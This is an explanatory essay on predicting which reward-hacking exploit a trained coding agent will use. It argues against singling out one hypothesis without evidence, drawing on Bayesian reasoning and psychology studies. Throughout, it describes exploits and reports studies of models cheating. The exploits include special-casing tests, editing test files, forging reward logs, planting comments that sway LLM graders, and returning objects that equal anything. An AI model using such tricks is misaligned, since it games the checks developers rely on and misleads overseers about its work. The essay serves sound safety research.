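# Predicting Which Weakness an AI Agent Will Exploit: The Error of Privileging One Hypothesis

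## Trained agents, reward and the weaknesses they may exploit

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and writing code, using the results of each action to choose the next. Most current agents run on large language models, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, an automatic process scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score rarely captures everything the developers wanted, so an agent can earn a high score for behaviour that nobody intended. AI safety researchers try to predict this behaviour.

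A common mistake is to notice one flaw in the training setup, such as a reward signal the agent could tamper with, and assume the agent will exploit it. The setup is consistent with many other predictions. Judging this one requires knowing something about how training changes an agent and how many flaws even an ordinary setup contains.

### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

Training changes an agent's policy, which Lambert (2025), in the language-model training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random, but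 after many rounds of trial and error it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The reward is a number that the training process assigns to behaviour and uses to update the policy, and the thermostat needs no information about that number for the process to work.

A language model starts from a much better position than the thermostat because it has already learned from an enormous body of text. It has tendencies from that text, including some that reflect what programmers do when a test fails. The model's policy before reinforcement learning begins is called the base policy, and it largely determines which behaviours appear early enough for training to score them.

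The update itself follows a short rule, which Lambert writes in roughly this form:

Δθ ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. Ψ measures how well the action turned out, so the update makes the action more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

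Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one programming problem, and two of the eight programs pass all the tests. A common scoring rule for code gives 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. One standard method sets Ψ to each attempt's score minus the average score of the other seven. A passing attempt gets 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a failing one gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If one of the passing programs solves the problem and the other just contains the expected answers to the tests, both still get 0.86, and training reinforces both. A trick that appears in none of the eight attempts gets no direct reinforcement, however well it would have scored. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every Ψ would have been zero and the policy would not have changed.

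### A coding agent and its tests

A hypothetical coding agent works in a folder with four files: a problem description, a solution template, a set of test cases, and a script that runs the solution against them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses almost the same environment to study cheating, and lets the agent view, edit and run every file. The hypothetical setup also includes a grading model, which is a second language model that reads the finished program and scores it, and a log where the training system records each reward. The agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus the grading model's score.

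The agent can solve the problem. It can also special-case the visible tests by writing a program that recognises their inputs and returns the expected outputs. It can alter the test file so that a wrong program passes, or forge the reward record by editing the log. Or it can fill its program with confident comments that raise its score from the grading model.

A weakness is any feature of the task, the grader or the environment that lets an agent score well without doing what the developers intended. An exploit is a particular behaviour that takes advantage of a weakness. One weakness may allow several exploits. For example, an agent that can write to the test file can delete a failing test or change its expected answer. Reward hacking is getting high reward through an exploit instead of the intended behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines it similarly, and points out that training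 reinforces such behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution.

These definitions refer to what the developers intended. NIST, the US standards agency, took the same position in 2025 when it discussed cheating on AI evaluations. It said that a valid measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. The term "reward hacking" therefore describes a mismatch between score and purpose, without specifying the agent's motive.

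The flaws in the example also differ a good deal in what an agent would gain by exploiting them. Forging the reward record may gain nothing, even though it sounds like the most direct route. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that changing the number in a log file does not help if the training process computes its update from a separate copy. The log is a weakness only if the agent can edit it and training reads the reward from it.

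There is at least direct evidence that confident comments can sway graders. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put the comment "correct code" at the top of programs and asked language models to judge them. With the comment, GPT-4o accepted about 49% of wrong Python programs, up from about 37%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 35%, up from about 19%. Comments that presented the author as an expert had far less effect on both models. Both models are old, and a current grader might do better. Nobody trained an agent against these graders, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would learn to write such comments.

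### Three claims about the agent

A forecaster looking at this setup might make any of three claims. The general claim is that the agent will exploit some weakness. The specific claim is that it will exploit a particular weakness, for instance by altering the test file. The search claim is that, when given a new task, the agent looks for weaknesses by inspecting the grading for a way to score without doing the work. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

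The gap between the general and the specific claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose the forecaster assigns the chances below, where "uses" means the trained agent resorts to the exploit in at least one task in a hundred. The numbers are invented.

| Exploit | Weakness behind it | Chance that the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible tests | The agent can read the tests | 30% |
| Altering the test file | The agent can write to the tests | 15% |
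| Forging the reward record | Training reads rewards from a file the agent can edit | 2% |
| Confident comments | The grading model trusts what comments assert | 15% |
| Something not on the list | Unknown | 20% |

If the five are independent, the chance that the agent uses none of them is 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.40. The agent therefore has about a 60% chance of exploiting at least one, although no single row is above 30%. Independence is a simplifying assumption and is probably false. If every agent that uses any exploit also special-cases the tests, the chance of at least one exploit drops to 30%. If each agent uses at most one exploit, the chances add up to 82%. The gap between the chance of any one exploit and the chance of at least one grows with the number of weaknesses. With twenty independent weaknesses at 10% each, the chance of at least one exploit is 88%.

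The bottom row is the catch-all, which covers any possibility the forecaster did not list. It makes the general claim more likely without supporting any specific one, and it deserves a non-negligible share of the probability. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a group that evaluates AI systems, describes models that got hold of an existing solution to the task, a route that is not in the table.

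A specific claim also needs a frequency, such as the threshold of one task in a hundred, or at least a period, before anyone can check it. An agent that alters the test file once in a thousand tasks will almost certainly do so at some point in ten thousand tasks, but a prediction that it will do so on the next task will nearly always be wrong.

Real agents show a similar spread. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed one model's training attempts for seven kinds of shortcut and found frequencies ranging from under 4% to 30% of attempts. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%. The Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5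 divided its cheating among four methods.

Because of that difference, a developer who knows only that an agent will cheat does not yet know which repair will help. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, the change worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1 because it removed that model's main method of cheating, but it did nothing to stop special-casing.

The search claim, that an agent looks for weaknesses as such, is also distinct. An agent may special-case the tests on every task out of something like habit, because training strengthened that way of writing programs. On a task with hidden tests and a grading model that is easy to fool, this habit brings no reward, whereas an agent that looked for weaknesses would turn to the grader. If weaknesses are within easy reach, the search claim makes the general claim very likely, but it does not settle the specific one. An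 agent that inspects the grading will presumably exploit whatever it finds easiest, so the forecaster still has to know what that would be. The same is true of reward-seekers, agents that choose actions because they expect them to bring reward.

### Selection by training and search by the agent

The word "optimisation" causes part of the confusion because it covers two processes. Optimisation pressure is the tendency of a selection or search process to favour whatever scores higher on its criterion. Training exerts this pressure over thousands of updates, by comparing attempts and changing parameters, and its criterion is the reward. The trained agent may also run its own search within a single attempt, with its parameters fixed. It can consider several plans, try one, read the error message and try another. The criterion of that search might be passing the tests, satisfying the user, or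 something nobody has identified.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) draws this distinction, arguing that reward optimises an agent but that the agent does not necessarily optimise for reward. In one of its examples, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are probably about trash. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* relies more on reasoning from selection but makes the same distinction. It argues that training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to rewarded actions, and that some of those patterns choose actions for their expected results while others are closer to reflexes.

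Selection can produce exploitation without any search by the agent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had language models answer school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed their reasoning, then judge their own answers. Training on those judgments raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed near 0.20. The inflation disappeared when the reward came from the true answers instead. Zhou also found the pattern in code and competition mathematics without any training, by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one that the judge preferred. Since the model did not change, the extra exploitation must have come from the selection.

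In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that got past the judge after training were shorter on average than before, and tidy in form but with faulty arithmetic. Language models that act as judges are known to favour longer answers, so a forecaster might well have expected training to produce padding instead. That forecaster would have correctly predicted that the model would exploit the judge, but not how it would do so.

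An agent can also search for a way to pass while it is attempting a task. Some of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested returned a specially built object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests came out true. No parameters changed during those attempts, so whatever the models had learned in training, they fitted the trick to those particular tests on the spot. A standing disposition to look for weaknesses would go beyond this kind of search, though training could in principle strengthen one if searching for weaknesses led to reward often enough.

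Optimisation pressure on an imperfect score is a good reason to believe that an agent will exploit some weakness. *The Verification Horizon* even calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. Even if that is right, the pressure applies to every weakness that the agent's attempts happen to touch. It favours both altering the test file and special-casing over failing the tests, and the two earn the same test score when both make every test pass. A forecaster who singles out the test file must therefore know something more than that the agent will exploit a weakness, and it is difficult to say what.

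## What it means to privilege a hypothesis

Someone who singles out the test file without that further knowledge is privileging a hypothesis, which means giving one possibility attention or belief without evidence that favours it over the alternatives. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the name in a 2009 essay, *Privileging the Hypothesis*, and explained the error with the example of a murder investigation.

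### A name out of a hat

Yudkowsky imagines a stabbing in a city of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective admits that nothing points to any particular resident, but suggests that the police consider Mortimer Snodgrass, because he could have done it. Yudkowsky thinks this is already a mistake, even though the detective hasn't accused Mortimer, because there is no reason to single him out from the other residents. An informant's rumour would have justified the suggestion, even if it were inadmissible in court.

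Privileging a hypothesis leads people to misjudge the real evidence that comes later. Suppose three detectives investigating a murder in a city of a million people each name a personal enemy as the suspect: Mortimer, who has brown hair, Frederick, who has black hair, and Helen, who is blonde. A witness then reports seeing a brown-haired person leaving the alley, and the police conclude that Mortimer did it because he is the only one of the three who fits. But many other residents have brown hair, and the police never had a reason to think that the killer was one of the three. The report does count slightly against Mortimer, but it looks decisive only because the police are comparing him with two people instead of the whole city.

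A forecaster can make the same mistake about an agent. Suppose the forecaster has considered only the possibility that the agent will tamper with the test file, and then sees it get full marks for a program that does not work. The result fits tampering and special-casing the visible tests equally well, so it doesn't change the relative odds of those two exploits. A record showing that the test file changed during the attempt would favor tampering.

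### Counting the evidence in bits

A short calculation shows how far the police are from a case against Mortimer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | Mortimer did it) / P(evidence | someone else did it)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is the strength of the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, two bits quadruple them, and ten bits multiply them by about a thousand. If every resident is equally suspect at the start, the odds against Mortimer being guilty are 999,999 to 1. Raising the odds of his guilt to even takes a likelihood ratio of about a million, or 20 bits of evidence.

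Suppose half the city has brown hair. An accurate witness will certainly report brown hair if Mortimer is the killer, and about half the time if someone else is. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the report supplies one bit of evidence, and 19 more are needed.

| Evidence against Mortimer | Chance that he did it |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 bit (the witness) | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 |
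| 17 bits | about 12% |
| 20 bits | about 51% |
| 24 bits | about 94% |

Twenty clues as good as the witness's would be enough to identify one person only if the clues were independent. Brown hair and brown eyes often go together, so a witness who reports both gives less information than two independent clues would.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. It takes 27 bits of evidence to narrow the boxes down to about ten, and only 4 more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. Nearly seven eighths of the evidence therefore goes into finding which boxes deserve a closer look. In the murder case, narrowing the list to ten serious suspects would take almost 17 bits. The detective who pulls Mortimer's name out of a hat has skipped that work, and the police who go on to compare three names are doing only the easy part.

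These figures depend on the city having a known number of residents. Nobody has a count of the things an agent might do, and a forecaster can make the starting probability of any one of them almost arbitrarily small by dividing the alternatives more finely. Starting with equal chances also relies on the principle of indifference, which is contentious. A real forecaster usually has a handful of candidates with quite different chances, so the missing evidence may come to two or three bits rather than 20. In the invented table of exploits earlier, for example, altering the test file had a 15% chance, and raising that to 50% takes about 2.5 bits. The forecaster still has to find that evidence, and an observation that every exploit would explain equally well does not help to choose between them.

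### Low priors and detailed stories

A hypothesis can have a low prior, meaning a low probability before the evidence comes in, without being privileged. Someone who gives each of a city's million residents a one-in-a-million chance of being the culprit is being reasonable, and one of those hypotheses is true. One can also privilege a fairly likely hypothesis. A forecaster whose evidence supports a 30% chance of special-casing, but who plans as if it were 80%, makes the same error as the detective, though a smaller one.

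Privileging a hypothesis differs from the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. An example of the fallacy is thinking an agent is more likely to alter the test file and hide the change than to alter the test file at all. Those estimates contradict each other whatever the evidence. A forecaster who privileges a hypothesis can follow every law of probability, for instance by giving 80% to altering the test file and 5% to special-casing, and still be wrong to do so because nothing supports the 80%.

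The two errors overlap in long, specific predictions. Yudkowsky argues that people need evidence for each detail of a hypothesis, both to consider it in the first place and to believe it. Evidence that agents alter test files doesn't show that they conceal the changes, so a forecaster who predicts both needs evidence for each.

### Cheap evidence and informed guesses

People often acquire twenty bits of evidence in a second. *Strong Evidence is Common* (Xu, 2021) gives the example of an introduction. Before Mark Xu says his name, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that the name on his driving licence is Mark Xu. The odds have moved by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits. A reliable informant who named Mortimer could give the police as much evidence.

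An introduction is such strong evidence because people with other names hardly ever introduce themselves as "Mark Xu". The example shows that an improbable hypothesis doesn't always need an enormous investigation, but it doesn't help the detective, who has no informant. Commenting on Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff suggested that huge likelihood ratios mostly occur when evidence makes an improbable hypothesis worth considering, and much less often when it makes a serious candidate nearly certain. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, checking licences could never make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a name.

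Some evidence is also much weaker than it seems. In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, someone asks the author "are you evil?" and the author says no. That answer moves the odds by less than a factor of two, because evil people would also say no.

If a log shows that an agent ran a command to rewrite the expected answers in the test file, that line may be enough to establish what it did on that task. An agent's statement that it did not cheat is weaker evidence, like the answer to "are you evil?", because an agent that had cheated might say the same thing. But the log does not exist until the agent has acted, so a forecaster making a prediction before training has to rely on less direct evidence.

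Another defense of the detective is that the name is itself evidence. Experienced detectives presumably do not think of names at random. Suppose that, in earlier cases with no clues, this detective's first guess was right one time in a hundred. Then hearing the detective say "Mortimer" should raise the probability that Mortimer is guilty from one in a million to one in a hundred, which takes about 13 bits of evidence. This holds even if the detective cannot explain the hunch, as long as the record is real.

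In *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) rejects a more ambitious version of this idea, that people have a natural gift for thinking of the right theories, perhaps because evolution fitted their minds to the world. He replies that natural selection favoured whatever helped in the past, which gives no assurance about new theories. A theory is not more likely to be true because we were the ones to think of it. This seems right for speculation about the basic structure of matter, which had little to do with our ancestors' survival. There is less need to argue about human nature in the case of detectives and forecasters, because anyone can compare their earlier guesses with what happened.

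Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much weight to give a hunch about an agent. An exploit may come to mind because the forecaster has worked with similar agents, or because it featured in a famous thought experiment. If ten researchers expect an agent to tamper with its reward, but all took the idea from the same essay, their agreement should count as roughly one hunch.

### Attention, pursuit and belief

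Police going door to door can ask Mortimer where he was that night without any evidence against him. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish pursuing a hypothesis, which means spending time and money on developing or testing it, from accepting it, which in the simplest case means believing it. A hypothesis can be worth pursuing because it is easy to test, or because missing it would have serious consequences. An engineer can check in a moment whether an agent changed the test file, so it makes sense to check even if there is only a 1% chance that it did.

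Van Fraassen explains why such choices reveal little about belief. In an example from William James, a walker in the mountains has to jump over a crevasse or stay out for the night, and both a fall and the cold would mean almost certain death. If the walker jumps, we cannot infer that the walker expected to get across, because even a small chance was worth taking. Scientists who devote their careers to a theory face a milder version of this choice. They have to work on something, and may think the work worthwhile even if it exposes the theory's limits.

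Yudkowsky leaves little room for pursuing a hypothesis without evidence, and objects even to the police considering whether Mortimer did it. As a general rule this is too strict, since the police have to start somewhere. His underlying concern is more persuasive. People tend to look for evidence that confirms the idea they are considering, and they treat any idea under discussion as a contender, so evidence against another idea seems to support this one. Yudkowsky concludes that, when there are very many possible answers, attention without evidence is "more than halfway to belief without evidence". The essay supports this psychological claim with examples rather than experiments.

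Attention can go wrong without producing a false belief. In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, the philosopher Jessie Munton argues that a prejudice can consist entirely in which information a person finds most accessible, even if that information is accurate and well-founded. Hear This Idea's interview summary, *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, gives some examples. Esther's parents know true things about her, both good and bad, but the good things come to mind first. Mary has many accurate beliefs about Muslims, including favourable ones, but the word "Muslim" makes her think of widely reported terrorist attacks.

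Munton writes about prejudice against groups of people, but something similar can happen with hypotheses. Imagine a researcher who correctly believes that a certain agent is far more likely to special-case its tests than to forge its reward record. Yet when a score looks odd, the researcher thinks of forged records, and most of the monitoring code checks for them. None of the researcher's beliefs is false, but the monitoring will miss a good deal of special-casing.

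Uneven attention is not always a fault. Nobody minds that Esther's parents think of her good qualities first, and a rare exploit may deserve more monitoring than a common one if it would do more harm. In Munton's account, a person is prejudiced only when the information is "unduly" organised around a group. The researcher can reasonably ask whether something justifies the extra attention to forged records, such as the harm one would do, or whether they are simply the first exploit that comes to mind.

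### Doubt that spills onto one explanation

People can also promote an unusual explanation by pointing out problems with the usual ones. Yudkowsky describes this as letting uncertainty "slop" beyond the explanations it applies to. For example, a creationist may point to a dispute among evolutionary biologists, say that nobody knows which theory is right, and propose intelligent design. But the biologists are undecided between natural explanations, so their uncertainty is not a reason to abandon natural explanations, and even less a reason to choose one particular god.

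Yudkowsky's other example comes from quantum mechanics. The many-worlds interpretation had no agreed account of the Born probabilities, which are the chances of each possible measurement result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took this gap as a reason to keep considering single-world theories. Yudkowsky thought the answer was much more likely to come from some other theory with the usual features of physical law. Many physicists would disagree with his low opinion of single-world theories, but one can accept his point about misplaced doubt without sharing that opinion.

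When evidence counts against one hypothesis, the standard correct way to handle the doubt is to redistribute the probability it loses among all the others, including the catch-all. Ruhmkorff describes this in *Unconceived Alternatives and the Cathedral Problem* as part of a model of reasoning by elimination. If the evidence rules out the hypothesis altogether and does not bear on the others, each of them gets a share in proportion to the probability it already had.

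Suppose an agent's average score jumps overnight, and its developer considers the explanations below. The numbers are invented. The developer then finds that the new tasks were just as hard as the old ones.

| Explanation | Before the check | After the check | If the doubt slops onto forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new tasks were easier | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent began special-casing the tests | 30% | 75% | 30% |
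| The agent forged its reward record | 1% | 2.5% | 61% |
| Something else | 9% | 22.5% | 9% |

Forgery does become more likely, by the same factor of 2.5 as every other remaining explanation. The mistake is to give it the whole 60%. People rarely do this with explicit numbers. They more often say that the ordinary explanation has failed and that nobody can rule out forgery. That is true, but nobody has ruled out special-casing either.

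### Explanations missing from the list

The last row of the table is the catch-all, and leaving it out makes any short list look more conclusive than it is. Van Fraassen made this complaint about inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available explanation accounts best for the evidence. People can only choose among explanations that someone has proposed, so the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe it, they must already think that the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it. The police who settled on Mortimer chose the best of their three suspects, but they made the mistake of assuming that the killer was one of the three.

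Van Fraassen also offered a more drastic argument. Many theories that nobody has formulated would explain the evidence as well as the best current one, and since they contradict one another, most are false. If we know nothing else that bears on whether our own theory is true, we should treat it as a random member of this group, and therefore probably false. He thought something was wrong with this argument, but held that defenders of inference to the best explanation could not answer it on their own terms. For predictions about agents, the weak step is the assumption that we know nothing else, because developers can study how similar agents behaved.

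Philosophers disagree about how much the bad-lot objection weakens abductive inference. Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that if the objection were a serious problem, it would be a problem for every form of inference, and that it concerns something abductive inference was never meant to do. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, argue that whoever draws the conclusion should give reasons for thinking that the truth is among the options. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, keeps the method but restricts it to people who already have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. This last proposal suits forecasters well because it requires them to survey the obvious exploits before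 choosing one, which is demanding but possible, without having to imagine every exploit.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to argue that such lists are often incomplete. According to Votsis's review of Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), scientists have failed throughout history to conceive of theories that were about as well confirmed as the accepted ones, which Stanford calls unconceived alternatives. Ruhmkorff argues that if some unlisted theory is probably at least as plausible as the best listed one, the catch-all should start with at least as much probability as that listed theory. Suppose the best listed theory and the catch-all each start at 30%, and the other listed theories share the remaining 40%. Even if experiments eliminate all of those others, the best theory only reaches 50%. It is also hard to find evidence against the catch-all, because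 nobody can say what an unknown theory predicts.

Ruhmkorff thinks the history proves less than Stanford claims. At most, he argues, it shows that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, which leaves open whether a particular field has any. Other philosophers want to see a rival before they worry about one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Philip Kitcher's challenge to "give us a rival explanation", which he says he will then consider to see if it is serious enough to matter. That demand is reasonable when a theory has survived decades of attempts to replace it, but much less so when the theory is a quickly written list of exploits.

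Making the list formally complete does not solve the problem either. "The agent will alter the test file" and "the agent will not alter the test file" cover every possibility, but the second includes honest work along with every other exploit, so it predicts hardly anything. Ruhmkorff gives a similar example from the study of human origins. Researchers could once list three options: modern humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, or in both. As genetic data accumulated, they came to compare many theories that differed in how much modern and archaic populations interbred, and the three options did not distinguish between these theories.

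When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, ordinary Bayesian reasoning has no rule for assigning it a probability. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) propose giving the new hypothesis part of the catch-all's probability. The catch-all keeps the rest, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, for a careless one. If she began with equal probabilities, carelessness is now more than three million times as probable as care. The comparison is correct, but the result was very unlikely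 under both hypotheses, which suggests that she has left one out. She then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would always give five positives, so if she gives this hypothesis the same starting probability as the others, it is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

This result depends heavily on the equal starting probabilities. If contaminated strips turn up in only one inspection in a thousand, and the inspector splits the remaining probability equally between the two kinds of kitchen, contaminated strips are only about 6 times as likely as a careless kitchen, down from 3,125 times. The inspector still has good reason to suspect the strips, but not an overwhelming one.

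Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to give the catch-all a definite probability, arguing that it has no content from which to estimate one. They accept that the inspector can then say how probable the listed hypotheses are relative to one another, but not how probable any of them is outright. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their method also loses a guarantee of ordinary Bayesian reasoning, that beliefs will eventually converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a revised method that keeps a version of it. A forecaster who has to say how likely an agent is to exploit anything at all needs at least a rough probability for the catch-all, and could base it on how often earlier agents did something that nobody had listed.

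The inspector had a reason to suspect contaminated strips, because contamination would explain her surprising result. But a single infected sauce on all five dishes would also explain it, and she has not considered that. If she now announces that the strips are to blame, she is privileging a hypothesis just as the police did, despite the factor of 3,125, because the sauce explanation would get the same factor. To tell the two apart, she needs a test whose expected result differs between them, such as dipping another strip from the same packet into clean water.

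## Why forecasters overrate the path they have pictured

The food inspector blamed her test strips because she had not thought of the infected sauce. Psychologists have studied this kind of oversight since the 1970s by hiding some of the possibilities from people and measuring how they redistribute the probability. People assign most of it to the possibilities they can still see. In other experiments, people judged an outcome more likely after merely imagining it or reading a plausible cause for it.

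### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with each main cause branching into more specific ones. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one to test whether people notice what a list leaves out. The tree covered the reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students saw either the full tree or a shortened one, and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

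One shortened tree left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to those three branches and another 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw the shortened tree should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper by the same researchers, gives these figures.

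| Group | Branches removed | People | "All other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the removed branches' probability to the branches that remained. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely. A forecaster with a short list may therefore overestimate the probability of the listed routes and underestimate the probability of the outcome.

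Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But in their data, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", compared with about 16% for students with the same shortened tree. Experience probably helped, though the groups of mechanics were very small. The study also compared these estimates with other people's estimates for the full tree, not with repair records, so it reveals an inconsistency without showing whose estimates were closer to the truth.

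Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people gave "all other problems" too little probability mainly because the missing causes didn't come to mind. The error grew when people couldn't tell which branch a cause belonged to. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether people might have a good reason for their low estimates, such as assuming that whoever drew the tree had included the important causes. They varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree and found that this explanation accounted for none of the error.

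### Imagining an outcome

People often judge how likely an event is by its "availability", the psychologists' term for how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but a possibility can also come to mind easily because somebody has just mentioned it.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether merely imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely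 to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined. Explaining it made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough. But the result for the season record suggests that the effect is inconsistent, and that people may resist it when they predict something more concrete.

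Making the alternatives easier to imagine can have a similar effect. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors seemed to give the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

The evidence that vivid news stories distort people's estimates is weaker than it once seemed. Slovic and colleagues describe research from the 1970s in which people estimated the number of deaths from 41 causes. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke in fact killed about 11 times as many. Two American newspapers had published about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed nearly 100 times as many people. According to the Technical University of Munich (2024), the psychologist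 Thorsten Pachur reanalysed these data together with two later studies. Pachur confirmed that newspapers gave dramatic deaths too much coverage, but participants in the later studies did not misjudge dramatic risks the way the original group did.

### Adding a cause or a motive

Forecasters usually give a reason for a prediction, and the reason can make the prediction seem more probable than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

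The forecasters gave an average probability of 0.47% to the invasion and suspension together, but only 0.14% to a suspension with or without an invasion, which must be at least as likely. They made a similar mistake about oil. Their average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22%, and it rose to 0.36% when the question added a dramatic increase in prices.

This is the conjunction fallacy, but only at the level of the group. No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The question about Poland may have reminded people of a route to the suspension that they had overlooked, in which case they were right to give higher estimates. That would mean the first group had left out a route they would have taken seriously.

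People also make this mistake when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr. F. had been picked at random from the participants in a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is wrong for the same reason as before, but 58% chose it. When the second option instead said that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and a different man, Mr. G., was over 55, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The students seem to have responded largely to the link between age and heart attacks.

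A motive can have the same effect as a cause. Another group of students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered but secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. Among students whose list said simply that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. Among those whose list said he had killed the employee to prevent him from talking to the police, 50% did. Yet the version without a motive must be at least as likely, because it also covers the many other reasons he could have had for killing the employee.

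In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive tends to make people judge an act more likely when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't the first thing they would think of. The prediction that an agent will alter its test file to hide a failure fits this description rather well.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of why probabilities change when a list becomes longer or shorter. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the probability that someone gives to A is

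P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to that person. A vague description usually gets less support than a detailed description of the same event. "Homicide", for instance, tends to get less support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". Spelling out what a hypothesis includes, which psychologists call unpacking it, therefore tends to raise its probability. Unpacking the alternative lowers it.

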